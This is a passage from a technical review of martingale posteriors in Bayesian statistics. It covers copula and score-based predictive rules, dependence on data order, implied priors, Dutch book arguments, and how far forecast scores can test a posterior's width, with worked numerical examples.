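The correlation ρ controls how smooth the forecast is, as a bandwidth does. As ρ approaches 1, the bump that each observation adds to the forecast narrows to a spike, and with gains of 1/i the rule becomes the Bayesian bootstrap. Fong and colleagues choose the ρ with the best total log score for one-step forecasts of the observed data. For the velocities of 82 galaxies, a standard test case, this gave ρ = 0.93.

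Resampling with this rule is fast. When yᵢ₊₁ is drawn from Pᵢ, the value Pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the computer can draw that value directly without simulating the observation. For the galaxies, computing a thousand posterior densities took 2 seconds on a graphics processor. The Dirichlet process mixture took 25 seconds on an ordinary processor, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual way to simulate from a posterior. The two methods gave similar densities, though those from the copula rule tended to have four peaks and those from the mixture five.

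Hahn, Martin and Walker suggested a gain of 1/(i + 1). It worked well for forecasting, but when Fong and colleagues used it for resampling, the posterior had too little spread. They replaced it with

αᵢ = (2 − 1/i) / (i + 1)

Both gains are 1/2 for the first observation, but the new one soon becomes nearly twice as large. For the tenth observation it is 0.173 instead of 0.091. The new gain comes from the same mixture model, under the simplifying assumption that every observation belongs to its own cluster.

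The proofs do not fully cover the rule that people use. P_∞ exists because the rule is c.i.d., but with the new gain, Fong and colleagues proved that it has a density only for a single variable and only if ρ is below 1/√3, or about 0.58. In their single-variable density examples, the chosen ρ was between 0.77 and 0.93. They conjecture that the restriction is unnecessary. They also proved that Pₙ approaches the true distribution as real data accumulate, but only for gains of a/(i + 1) with a below 2/5. The gain they recommend for resampling has a close to 2.

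A copula rule can be extended to several variables by multiplying together one copula density per variable. The martingale property holds if each factor uses the variable's conditional distribution given the variables before it, but fails after the first observation if each factor uses the variable's marginal distribution. The statistician must therefore choose an order for the variables, though Fong and colleagues found that the order made little difference in practice. On four public datasets with 13 to 32 variables, the conditional version predicted held-out data better than a normal distribution, a kernel estimate or an approximate Dirichlet process mixture.

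### Moving an estimate along the score

Someone who trusts a parametric model can keep its form and let only the estimate of θ change. The computer draws an observation from the model at the current estimate, revises the estimate as if the draw were real, and repeats. Holmes and Walker call this a parametric Bayesian bootstrap. Their normal example, in which the estimate is the sample average, is the simplest case. For other models they suggest using the score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation:

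s(y, θ) = ∂ log f_θ(y) / ∂θ

A positive score means that a slightly larger θ would make y more probable. When y comes from the model with parameter θ, the score has mean zero in all regular models. An update of the form

θₘ₊₁ = θₘ + εₘ s(Yₘ₊₁, θₘ)

therefore makes the estimate a martingale, whatever the step size εₘ.

*Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions* (Cui and Walker, 2025) derives this update as an approximation to Bayes' rule. After one more observation, the posterior mean of a regular model changes by the posterior variance times the score, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/m. A statistician without a posterior doesn't have this variance, but posterior variances normally shrink like 1/m, so the step size can too.

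Fong and Yiu (2026), in *Asymptotics for a class of parametric martingale posteriors*, also divide by the Fisher information I(θ), which is the variance of the score:

θₘ₊₁ = θₘ + s(Yₘ₊₁, θₘ) / [(m + 1) I(θₘ)]

Other step sizes can replace 1/(m + 1), provided that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

Suppose a switchboard averaged 4 calls an hour over ten hours. In the Poisson model the score is y/θ − 1 and the information is 1/θ, so their ratio is y − θ. If the computer draws 6 calls for the eleventh hour, the estimate rises by (6 − 4)/11, to 4.18. As the draws continue, the estimate converges to a limit with mean 4 and variance 4(1/11² + 1/12² + …), or about 0.38. The ordinary posterior from a prior proportional to 1/θ, which Holmes and Walker use for comparison, has mean 4 and variance 0.4.

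The choice of model determines how much an unusual value changes the estimate. In a normal model, a draw 10 units above the estimate has ten times the effect of a draw 1 unit above it. A Student-t model has heavier tails, which make outliers more probable, so they have less effect. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, a draw at distance d changes the estimate in proportion to 6d/(3 + d²). This expression equals 1.5 at a distance of 1 but only 0.58 at a distance of 10.

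Unlike a probability, which stays between 0 and 1, an estimate may be unbounded, so its convergence needs an extra condition. Fong and Yiu give one that involves only a single step. The mean of Z⁴, where Z is the score divided by the information, must be at most B + Cθ⁴ for some constants B and C. For a normal model with mean 0 and unknown variance θ, the mean of Z⁴ is 60θ⁴, so the estimate converges.

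The posterior from such a rule differs slightly from any that Bayes' rule would give, but Cui and Walker argue that the difference is no larger than is usual between two Bayesians with different priors. In the earlier normal example with ten observations, the posterior variance is 0.095, which lies between the 0.100 from a flat prior and the 0.091 from a standard normal prior.

Each simulation has to stop after a finite number of observations, and stopping early makes the posterior too narrow. With ten real observations and a normal mean, stopping at a total of 30 observations leaves out about a third of the variance. Fong and Yiu proved that the part left out is approximately normal, so they add one normal draw with the right variance at the end. In an example with ten exponential observations, this method produced 50,000 posterior draws in less than a thousandth of a second. The draws closely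 matched those from running every simulation to 20,000 observations, which took 6.4 seconds.

### Rules that are almost c.i.d.

Although the estimate is a martingale in these parametric rules, the forecasts usually are not. In the normal model with variance 1 and ten observations, the forecast for the next observation has variance 1 around the current estimate θ̂. The forecast for the one after that has variance 1 + 1/121, because the estimate will have changed by then. The sequence is therefore not c.i.d., but it is very close, because the probabilities that the two forecasts give any event differ by at most about 0.002.

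Battiston and Cappello turned this kind of closeness into a definition. The total variation distance between two distributions, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. A sequence is almost c.i.d. if, for every n, there is a number ξₙ, which may depend on the past, such that

TV(forecast of Yₙ₊₂ given the first n, forecast of Yₙ₊₁ given the first n) ≤ ξₙ

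A c.i.d. sequence has ξₙ = 0 throughout. Any sequence at all meets the definition with ξₙ = 1, so the useful condition is that the ξₙ have a finite expected sum:

E(ξ₀ + ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …) < ∞

Battiston and Cappello prove that the forecasts then converge to a random distribution and that the sequence is asymptotically exchangeable. The total drift that remains after a late enough step is negligible, so it can't prevent convergence. For the normal rule ξₙ is proportional to 1/(n + 1)², which has a finite sum. Under some smoothness conditions the same holds for parametric bootstraps in general, including the one with Student-t errors. Drifts proportional to 1/n would not qualify, because their sum is infinite. (In the same year Leisen and colleagues proposed a similar relaxation, in which the bound may differ from event to event.)

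These rules do not satisfy the second condition of Fong and colleagues, that P_∞ should average to the present forecast. In the normal example, the forecast for the next observation has variance 1, but P_∞ averages to a distribution with variance 1.095. Battiston and Cappello show that forecasts approach this average as they extend further ahead. The average is the better forecast here because it includes the uncertainty about the mean. Its variance is close to the 1.1 that a Bayesian with a flat prior would give for every future observation.

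The new class also includes kernel estimators, long used to estimate smooth densities. A kernel forecast places a bump on each observation and averages the bumps. In Battiston and Cappello's sequential version, the i-th bump has width hᵢ and stays fixed once placed. Each simulated value is an earlier value plus noise, and it gets its own bump, which spreads the forecast further. The copula rule avoids this by shrinking its bumps towards the centre. A kernel rule makes no such correction, so it is c.i.d. only if the bumps have zero width, which makes it the Bayesian bootstrap. Mike West proved much the same result for ordinary kernel estimators in 1991 and asked whether any statistical model lies behind them.

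According to Battiston and Cappello, the rule gives a valid posterior in the limit if the bumps narrow fast enough. Widths of hₙ = e⁻ⁿ satisfy their condition, but widths that fall like a power of n do not, including the n^(−1/5) usually recommended for density estimation. With exponential narrowing, the width is below 0.0001 by the tenth observation, so the simulated values are almost exact copies of earlier ones and the rule is very close to the Bayesian bootstrap.

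Slower narrowing may still lead to convergence, since the condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. However, it can make the simulated populations much more spread out, on average, than the forecast they started from. With normal bumps, the k-th observation raises the expected mean square of the forecast by hₖ²/k. For hₖ = k^(−1/5) and a simulation that starts from 100 real observations, these increases add up to about 0.40, which is large if the data have a variance near 1. Battiston and Cappello suggest using narrow bumps to generate the data and an ordinary bandwidth to estimate the density from the completed dataset. Nobody has yet shown whether the limit of the kernel rule itself has a density.

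The same construction works for regression, where the bumps spread over the predictors as well as the outcome. Bumps of a particular shape give a sequential version of an idealised random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The connection holds for trees that split at random, and only as the number of trees and the sample size grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to the forests people fit in practice.

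Under some predictive rules, neither the forecast nor the parameter is a martingale, but certain moments of the forecast are. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* mixes a parametric model with the empirical distribution and gives the model less weight as the data grow. The model therefore helps when there are few observations, and has less influence later if it is wrong. Updating the model's parameter θ along the score would make it drift, because some of the simulated values come from the empirical distribution instead of the model. The method instead chooses θ by matching the model's moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) to those of the data, using as many moments as the model has parameters. The model and the empirical distribution then have the same values for these moments, so the moments are martingales, and under mild conditions θ converges along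 with them.

### The order of the data

The heights of ten children have no natural order, but the copula rule gives a different Pₙ for each order in which we enter them. The gain Fong and colleagues recommend can make the difference large. Suppose we use it in the coin rule, whose update has the form that the copula rule approaches as ρ tends to 1. The last of ten tosses then has a weight of 0.173 in the forecast, and the first only 0.020. After seven heads and three tails, the forecast of heads is 0.87 if the tails came first and 0.52 if they came last. The gain 1/(i + 1) would have weighted all ten tosses equally, but it gave posteriors that were too narrow.

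Because Pₙ depends on the order of the data, Fong and colleagues compute it for several random orders and average the results. They report that ten orders are enough in practice. Resampling then starts from this average and uses the ordinary update. They don't average over orders of the simulated data, because asymptotic exchangeability makes that order matter less and less.

Averaging the coin forecast over ten random orders of the data reduces its dependence on the order but doesn't remove it. With seven heads and three tails, the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.074 across random orders. The average of ten orders has a standard deviation of 0.023, so two statisticians with the same data could easily report 0.68 and 0.71. With 100 tosses and the same share of heads, the two standard deviations are about 0.026 and 0.008. The coin is a harsh test, since the copula rule is smoother when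 ρ is well below 1, but it suggests using more orders for small datasets.

Catalano, Fasano and Rebaudo, in *A discussion of “Martingale posterior distributions” by Fong, Holmes and Walker*, raise the same concern. Dependence on the order of the observations vanishes as the sample grows, but it can still matter for the sample at hand. They would prefer rules that treat the observations as exchangeable at every fixed sample size, even if the observations can't be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence. Such rules might break the usual requirement that the probabilities for n observations follow from those for n + 1. They also suggest relaxing the martingale condition, as Battiston and Cappello later did.

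If a coin rule's forecasts ignore the order of past tosses and are also a martingale from the first toss on, the sequence is exchangeable, so the rule has a prior. A rule without a prior must therefore lack at least one of these properties. In the example, averaging the forecast over every possible order of the first ten tosses gives heads a probability of 0.6960 on toss 11, and the order no longer matters. But if toss 11 is drawn from that forecast and the statistician averages again over all orders of the eleven tosses, the expected forecast for toss 12 is 0.6963. Because of this small drift, the averaged rule is no longer exactly a martingale.

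The other two families depend less on the order of the real data. Running the score update through the real observations would make the starting estimate depend on their order, and its accuracy would depend on careful tuning of the step sizes. Fong and Yiu therefore start from the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the data most probable, which is the same for every order. The kernel rule gives each observation the same weight, and the order affects only the widths of the bumps. Battiston and Cappello wonder whether such a rule, even though its forecasts drift, might be closer to exchangeability than a c.i.d. rule that depends heavily on the order. Nobody has proposed a measure of closeness to exchangeability that counts both drift and dependence on order.

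Without exchangeability, the order of the simulated observations matters too, so the first two don't have the same joint distribution as the second and third. Holmes and Walker know of no practical consequence of this, but they add that anyone who considers exchangeability essential to Bayesian uncertainty will do best with a prior and Bayes' rule.

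## The case for keeping priors over parameters

A statistician who never writes down a prior may still be using one. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so dividing a posterior by the likelihood gives the prior it implies. Rossell did this in *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions* for two martingale posteriors, each computed from 100 observations. When the data were tosses of a fair coin, the implied prior put little probability near 0.5, the true value of θ. When the data were normal with mean 5 and variance 1, the implied prior was centred around the sample mean, so nobody could have chosen it before seeing the data.

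Simple rules produce both patterns. After h heads in n tosses, the Bayesian bootstrap gives a Beta(h, n − h) posterior, and dividing it by θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) leaves

1 / [θ(1 − θ)]

This curve is lowest at one half and rises without limit towards 0 and 1. For normal data with variance 1, Holmes and Walker use a rule that draws each new value around the current mean. After ten observations, its posterior has variance 0.0952, while the likelihood is shaped like a normal curve with variance 0.1. Dividing the posterior by the likelihood gives the implied prior, a normal curve around the sample mean with a variance of about 2. This variance stays near 2 in larger samples, so the implied prior carries about as much information as half an observation and hardly affects the posterior.

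The choice of prior can greatly change a Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayes factor favours an exactly fair coin over one with unknown θ by 8 to 1 if θ has a uniform prior. A Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior, which is close to the bootstrap's curve, gives almost the same posterior for θ but raises the Bayes factor to about 400 to 1. This prior puts nearly all its probability on coins that almost always land the same way, and the marginal likelihood averages over those coins too. This is Rossell's worry about the coin example. A prior that follows the sample mean makes the marginal likelihood too high instead, because the model is never penalised for a prior centred far from the data. In the normal example, if the sample mean is 5, a prior with variance 2 centred there gives the data a marginal likelihood about 500 times larger than the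 same prior centred at 0.

Rossell adds that Fong and colleagues never claimed to have removed the prior, and sees data-dependent priors as an interesting route to "objective" Bayesian methods. However, *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026), a paper on directional data, calls the martingale posterior "prior-free", but only in the sense that nobody specifies an explicit prior on the parameter.

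One answer to Rossell is that the division needs a likelihood for θ, and a rule for a population's median may not have one. There is also another way to find a rule's prior. *TabMGP* (2025), which uses a neural network as its predictive rule, points out that any rule with a well-defined limit gives a posterior, whether or not the rule is a martingale. If the simulation starts before there are any data, the same limit gives a prior, and this prior can't depend on the data.

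*Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson, 2026) works out the implied prior exactly for one family of predictive rules. Recursive least squares is an old method for updating a regression one observation at a time. The user supplies starting coefficients β₀ and a matrix V₀, which controls how far early observations can move them. The next outcome is drawn from a distribution around the current regression line, with a variance the user also chooses. If that distribution is normal, the implied prior and the posterior are normal too.

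The simplest case has no predictors, only an unknown mean θ whose estimate starts at 0, with V₀ = 1 and a noise variance of 1. After n observations with sum s, the estimate is s/(n + 1). If every forecast has variance 1, running the rule before any data are observed gives θ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/2² + 1/3² + …, or 0.645. But if ten observations average 2, dividing the posterior by the likelihood gives a normal curve with mean 0.61 and variance 0.66. The two "priors" disagree because the sequence is not exchangeable. If the forecast after n observations instead has variance 1 + 1/(n + 1), to allow for the uncertainty in the mean, both calculations give a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rule is the ordinary Bayesian model. Agnoletto and colleagues show that the same correction works for regression in general.

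The data dependence that Rossell found measures how far a rule departs from exchangeability. In this example the departure is small and the user can remove it. The prior remains, and the user chose it by setting β₀ and V₀, which act as its mean and covariance whatever they are called. With heavy-tailed forecasts the implied prior has no formula, but a statistician can and should still simulate and examine it.

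### Bets and updates

The oldest argument for Bayes' rule uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. The person who gave probability 0.6 to both heads and tails would accept such a set, and so would people who change their probabilities in a way that departs from Bayes' rule.

Suppose someone uses Laplace's rule today, giving probability 1/2 to heads on the first toss and 1/3 to heads on both of the first two. After a head, the rule would give 2/3 for another head, but this person will say 0.6. An opponent sells them a ticket for £10 that pays £30 if both tosses are heads, and buys a ticket from them for £9 that pays £18 if the first toss is a head. If the first toss is a tail, both tickets are worthless and the opponent is £1 ahead. If it is a head, the opponent collects £18 and uses it to buy back the £30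 ticket, which is now priced at 0.6 × £30 = £18, and is again £1 ahead. Only a forecast of 2/3 after a head, which conditional probability requires, rules out a guaranteed profit of this kind.

The argument supports priors less than people often suppose, because the opponent can't exploit any predictive rule that is fixed before the first observation, whether or not it corresponds to a prior. Such a rule defines a single joint probability for the whole sequence, and each forecast is a conditional probability under it. Even the rule heads²/(heads² + tails²) is safe from exploitation once it has a first forecast.

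An analyst whose forecasts depend on the order of the data, but who thinks that order is irrelevant, can be made to lose money. For example, the analyst might apply the coin rule, with gains of 1/2 and 1/4, to three patients, A, B and C, with recovery in place of heads. A ticket pays £64 if A and C recover and B does not. Under the rule, the ticket is worth £4.50 if the analyst enters the patients in the order A, B, C, and £3.50 in the order B, A, C. Because the analyst regards both orders as equally good, they will sell the ticket at £3.50 and buy it at £4.50, losing £1 for certain. Exchangeable forecasts avoid this because they give the ticket the same price in every order.

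A martingale posterior also loses the guarantee that updating in two steps gives the same result as updating once with all the data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker called this property coherence in 2016. Fong and colleagues write that by bypassing the likelihood and prior "we must forsake the usual coherence of belief updating and exchangeability".

How much this matters depends on the rule. Suppose two batches of ten normal observations average 1 and 3. The rule that draws around the current mean, applied to all twenty, gives a posterior centred at 2. If a statistician instead takes the rule's posterior from the first batch as a prior and updates it on the second by Bayes' rule, the centre is 1.975, because the first batch counts as about ten and a half observations. The difference is about a ninth of the posterior's standard deviation. It could be larger for a rule with a setting that the statistician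 tunes on the data, such as the correlation ρ in the copula rule. A second batch then changes ρ, which changes how the rule would have treated the first batch. The new forecasts are no longer conditional probabilities under the old rule, so the £1 opponent could in principle exploit them. The same is true for a Bayesian who picks a new model after looking at the data, as most applied Bayesians do.

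In place of the usual coherence, Fong and colleagues ask for "predictive coherence", their name for the two conditions of convergence and no drift. They leave open how this relates to Dutch books. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, help to show what a martingale condition does and does not secure, by separating three properties of a series of forecasts:

- Admissibility: no other rule has an expected score at least as good for every θ and better for some θ.
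- Coherence under a single prior: one prior produces the forecasts at every sample size.
- Self-consistency: the forecasts are a martingale if the data come from the forecasts themselves.

Coherence under a single prior implies self-consistency, and also admissibility if the prior leaves out no possible value of θ and some technical conditions hold. Self-consistency does not imply coherence or admissibility. A counterexample is the rule that forecasts the next toss with the observed share of heads, h/n. This rule is a martingale under its own forecasts, but its expected logarithmic score is infinitely bad for every n and every θ strictly between 0 and 1, because all n tosses could land the same way and the next one differently. Ten tosses of a fair coin all agree with probability only 1 in 512, but the penalty if the next toss differs is infinite. The rule (h + 1/2)/(n + 1), which comes from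 a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, has a finite expected score and so beats h/n at every such θ.

The Bayesian bootstrap also predicts with the observed share, so the result bears directly on the simplest martingale posterior. But the result depends on the score. Under the Brier score, which never exceeds 1, no other rule beats h/n at every θ. Admissibility also doesn't guarantee coherence. A forecaster who uses the uniform prior when n is even and the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior when n is odd makes an admissible forecast every time. Yet after one head, this forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.75 on toss 2 and, on average, 0.69 on toss 3.

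Polson and Zantedeschi argue that h/n fails because two probability laws have been confused. The martingale property holds when the rule generates its own data, whereas admissibility concerns data from the coin. A defender of priors can fairly conclude that being a martingale is a weak recommendation for a rule. Cui and Walker reply that requiring exchangeability between the observed and missing data adds constraints that often make inference difficult, and that a posterior exists without it. That is true, but the existence of a posterior does not answer the Dutch book argument, which is about whether a bettor can be made to lose for certain.

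### When people know more about θ than about the data

People sometimes find it easier to have opinions about parameters than about data, which weakens the case for starting from predictions. Suppose a student measures the acceleration due to gravity with a home-made pendulum, and ten readings average 9.95 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The student had no idea beforehand how much the readings would scatter, but can look up in any physics book that gravity on the Earth's surface lies between about 9.76 and 9.84. The Bayesian bootstrap puts more than 95% of its probability above that range. A normal prior with mean 9.80 and standard deviation 0.02 gives a posterior mean of 9.81, assuming a noise standard deviation of 0.2.

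The student could try to put the same knowledge into a predictive rule. A Pólya urn whose initial guess counts for a thousand readings would hold the mean in place, but it would also fix the scatter, about which the student knows nothing. The normal rule that Fortini and colleagues derived from exchangeability would work, but it requires the correlation between any two readings. The value that matches this prior is 0.01, and it is hard to imagine anyone arriving at that number without starting from the prior.

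In Rossell's experience, a predictive distribution is sometimes easier to elicit than a prior, but the reverse is often true. His example is regression, where a prior on the coefficients implies a prior on R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain. Researchers usually have a view about that share. Suppose a model has ten unrelated predictors, each scaled to variance 1, and noise of variance 1. If each slope has a standard normal prior, the predictors contribute a variance equal to the sum of ten squared standard normal variables. The median of that sum is 9.3, so the median of R² is about 0.90. A psychologist who expects the predictors to explain 30% of the variance would reject this prior, and could bring the median down to 0.30 by giving each slope a standard deviation of 0.21. A forecast for one person would be much less help. It is symmetric around zero under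 either prior, and the psychologist would have to judge how its width should vary with the person's ten scores.

Leaving out such knowledge is especially harmful when events are rare. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* gives the example of hundreds of healthy people and no case of a disease. If 300 people are all healthy, the Bayesian bootstrap puts all its probability on a prevalence of zero. A uniform prior gives an expected prevalence of 0.33%, a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior gives 0.17%, and a Beta(1, 999) prior, which reflects earlier experience of about one case per thousand people, gives 0.08%. The highest of these estimates is about four times the lowest, and the data can't determine which is right. The *Comments* accept that the result must depend on prior information, and propose a distribution for future data that includes stronger model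 information. That distribution is predictive, but a statistician couldn't derive it from the sample alone.

Fong and colleagues say that the choice of a predictive rule can include outside knowledge, and they find it no more subjective than choosing a likelihood. In the abstract of a talk, Holmes (2023) describes modelling from the data in hand "with or without a prior". Catalano and colleagues expect the predictive approach to make priors easier to elicit in some settings. These arguments are most convincing for parameters with no meaning outside their model, such as the weights of a flexible curve, because nobody has prior knowledge of them. For gravity, prevalence or R², the predictive rule that uses what people know usually comes from a prior. Rossell adds that the need to compute quickly leaves few predictive rules to choose from in practice.

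### Checking a prior through the data it implies

Bayesians who keep their priors argue that a prior and a likelihood together imply predictions about data, which anyone can check. This is their answer to Geisser's complaint that nobody can check a claim about something unobservable.

A prior predictive check tests a prior before the analysis. The statistician draws θ from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, repeats this many times and asks whether the results look like data the field could produce. For example, standard normal priors on the ten slopes of a psychology regression fail the check because the predictors explain far more of the variance in most of the simulated studies than psychologists see in real ones.

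In a posterior predictive check, the statistician draws values of θ from the posterior, uses each to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one, and compares some feature of the simulated datasets with the same feature of the real data. Suppose that twenty tosses give fourteen heads followed by six tails. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(15, 7). This posterior and the total log score of Laplace's rule are the same for every order of the tosses, so neither can reveal an odd order. But the real sequence switches between heads and tails only once, and only 0.8% of simulated sequences switch once or never. The check therefore casts doubt on the judgement that order is irrelevant, a problem that changing the prior on θ would not fix.

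Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, put such checks at the centre of Bayesian practice. On their account, going from prior to posterior mainly serves to work out what a model implies, so that the researcher can test the model and replace it if it fails. Strong assumptions are then an advantage, because they expose the model to more tests. Gelman and Shalizi see no use for posterior probabilities of competing models, and they consider Bayes factors too dependent on arbitrary features of a model to be worth calculating. Somebody who agrees with them will not worry about how an implied prior affects a Bayes factor.

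Gelman and Shalizi concede several of their critics' points. Richard Morey and colleagues objected to treating a prior as a way to stabilise estimates instead of as a real probability distribution. If the prior isn't a belief, it is unclear what the posterior means, or why anyone should care that data simulated from it look wrong. Gelman and Shalizi grant that a researcher who won't commit to the prior learns less when the model fails. Deborah Mayo asked how large a discrepancy has to be before it counts, and they admit that they still look at p-values or a graphical equivalent. Stephen Senn pointed out that a model chosen because it fits has different statistical properties from the whole procedure of choosing it. Gelman and Shalizi say they don't know how much this matters. The same doubt applies to a predictive rule tuned on the data and then used for resampling.

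These checks partly support the predictive view, because they judge the prior by what it implies about observable data, as de Finetti and Geisser wanted. A researcher who rejects standard normal priors on ten slopes because of the R² they produce is choosing a prior by its predictions. But the prior isn't redundant, because the parameters let a researcher move from a failed check to a better model. After the check fails on the twenty tosses, for instance, the researcher might let θ change at some unknown point. A predictive rule that fails the same check gives less indication of what to change.

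The predictive approach is still needed even with these checks. They help researchers who already have a model that can generate data and the time to revise it. Someone whose best forecasts come from a method with no prior would have to build a different model to use them. Prior predictive checks, like scores, also can't distinguish between priors that imply the same distribution for the data.

### What endless data leave uncertain

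Fong and colleagues start from the idea that a complete population would reveal the parameter exactly. Rossell objects that in some problems uncertainty remains no matter how much data we collect. His example is a regression that gains terms as the data grow, such as higher powers of a predictor, so that there are always far more coefficients than observations. If there are always ten times as many, with independent normal priors of equal variance, then n observations can inform at most n combinations of the 10n coefficients. The other combinations keep their prior distributions, so at least nine-tenths of the total prior variance remains at every sample size. Rossell concludes that the framework misses this uncertainty unless someone adjusts it.

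Agnoletto and colleagues' method can handle more coefficients than observations if the number of coefficients is fixed. They can simulate future people whose predictors vary in every direction, and the simulated outcomes eventually determine every coefficient. In the normal case with the corrected forecast variance, the combinations of coefficients that the real data don't inform end up with exactly their prior variance, as they would under Bayes' rule. The method doesn't work for Rossell's example because the list of coefficients never stops growing, and there is no final population from which to calculate them.

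A parameter can also stay uncertain because different values of it give the same data. Suppose a regression includes people's height twice, in centimetres and in inches, with both versions scaled to variance 1. The data can determine the sum of the two slopes but never their difference. Under ordinary Bayes with independent normal priors, the difference keeps its prior distribution. If recursive least squares starts both slopes at zero with equal weights, however, each simulated person moves them by the same amount. Their difference is then exactly zero in every simulation, so the result shows no uncertainty about a quantity the data can't determine. The conditions that Agnoletto and colleagues impose exclude this case. *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression* (2026) warns that the general problem is easy to miss, since the limit of the simulations can exist even when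 the data can't identify the parameter. The resulting distribution then doesn't describe a feature of the population, and is arguably not a valid posterior.

Advocates of the missing-data view can answer that they define θ as something calculated from the population, like its median or its best-fitting line. By that definition, a quantity that would still be unknown after seeing the whole population is not a parameter. This seems right for the two copies of height, because nobody needs to know the difference between their slopes.

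Some questions matter even though no amount of trial data can settle them. Suppose an endless trial shows that 60% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it, and we want to know what share recover with the drug but would not have recovered without it. If the drug harms nobody, the share is 10%. If it prevents recovery in 40% of patients, the share is 50%. Because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, no trial of this kind can determine which of these answers, or any in between, is right. A Bayesian with a prior on the share reports a posterior that never narrows to a point, and can say openly which part of it came from the prior. An analyst can also treat each patient's outcome under the treatment they didn't get as missing data and simulate it, but must first decide how probable recovery without the drug is for somebody who recovered with it. Data from such a trial can't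 show whether that probability is right.

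## How much of the posterior can be checked against outcomes

Outcomes can test only part of a martingale posterior, although people often defend starting from predictions by saying that outcomes can test a forecast but not a prior. The predictive rule's current forecast, Pₙ, sets the centre of the posterior, and anyone can score the rule's past forecasts against outcomes. The width comes from the updates the same rule would make after observation n, using data that nobody has seen.

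### Two rules with the same forecast

Suppose that after 100 tosses a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5, and that the coin rule supplies all later forecasts:

Pₖ = (1 − αₖ)Pₖ₋₁ + αₖYₖ

If the present forecast is P, a simulated toss with gain α moves it to P + α(1 − P) with probability P, and to P − αP with probability 1 − P. The average forecast stays at P, but the average of P(1 − P) shrinks by a factor of 1 − α². After endless simulation it has shrunk by the product of all these factors. Since the limit P_∞ still averages to P, its variance equals the total amount by which P(1 − P) has shrunk:

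Var(P_∞) = P(1 − P) [1 − (1 − α₁₀₁²)(1 − α₁₀₂²)(1 − α₁₀₃²) …]

With gains of 1/k, the product simplifies to 100/101, so the variance is 0.25/101 and the standard deviation is 0.050. With gains of 2/k, the product is (99 × 100)/(101 × 102), or 0.961, and the standard deviation is 0.099. The table compares these two forecasters with one who stops updating.

| After 100 tosses, with P = 0.5 | No more updating | Gains 1/k | Gains 2/k |
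|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that toss 101 is a head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that tosses 101 and 102 are both heads | 0.2500 | 0.2525 | 0.2550 |
| Probability that two tosses in the distant future are both heads | 0.2500 | 0.2525 | 0.2598 |
| Standard deviation of the posterior | 0 | 0.050 | 0.099 |
| Approximate 95% interval for θ | 0.5 only | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.69 |

Gains of 2/k make the interval twice as wide as gains of 1/k, but both give the same forecast for toss 101, and the chances they give of two heads in a row differ by only 0.0025. Other gains would give the posterior any standard deviation from 0 to 0.5 without changing that forecast.

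### When past scores can separate the rules

We can compare two sequences of gains by scoring their forecasts on real tosses. Suppose both rules forecast 0.5 after 100 tosses, and we keep tossing the same coin. Gains of 1/k give every new toss equal weight, while gains of 2/k give recent tosses more weight, so their forecasts vary more. If the coin has a fixed chance of heads, this extra variation slightly worsens the expected score at every toss. On the logarithmic score, the average difference at toss k is about 1/(6k) in the long run.

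The expected lead in total score of gains 1/k over gains 2/k grows extremely slowly. A lead of log 20 corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, and the expected lead reaches that level only after about nine billion tosses. Past scores can therefore separate the two rules in principle, but no real record of a single coin would be long enough.

More extreme gains are easier to reject. For a fair coin, a constant gain of 1/2 gives an average Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always states 1/2. A hundred tosses are usually enough to show the difference. So a record of scored forecasts puts some limits on the gains, provided the same formula produced the past forecasts and will produce the simulated ones.

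The update used to simulate future observations is often not the one that produced the starting predictive Pₙ. Fong and Yiu start their simulations from the maximum likelihood estimate, which does not come from their update, so the update has no forecasting record. An analyst could also compute Pₙ with one sequence of gains and resample with another. Even a perfect forecasting record up to observation n would then fit every column of the table equally well.

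Exchangeability would determine the later gains. If the order of the tosses does not matter, they must all have equal weight in the forecast, so a gain of α at one toss must be followed by a gain of α/(1 + α) at the next. A gain of 1/100 at toss 100 is followed by 1/101, 1/102 and so on, which gives the standard deviation of 0.050. The martingale condition does not constrain the later gains in this way, so a statistician who drops exchangeability can choose them, but must justify the choice with something other than the tosses already made.

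Some errors in the posterior's width do show up in one-step scores. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, study a rule for an unknown mean that draws each simulated value from a normal distribution around the current mean. They deliberately set that distribution's variance to κσ², where σ² is the variance of the data. The posterior variance of the mean is then close to κσ²/n, so κ = 1/2 halves it and makes the intervals too narrow. But on normal data, a forecaster who used κ = 1/2 would score about 0.15 worse per observation on the logarithmic score than one who used the right variance. After 100 observations, the forecaster with the right variance would typically have given the data a density more than four million times higher.

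The posterior variance can also be halved while the forecast of the next observation stays exactly as good as before. This happens if each forecast keeps the right variance but the mean moves by 0.71/k of the forecast error instead of 1/k. The posterior variance depends on the squares of these steps, and 0.71² is about 0.5.

### Posterior spread and the way a rule learns

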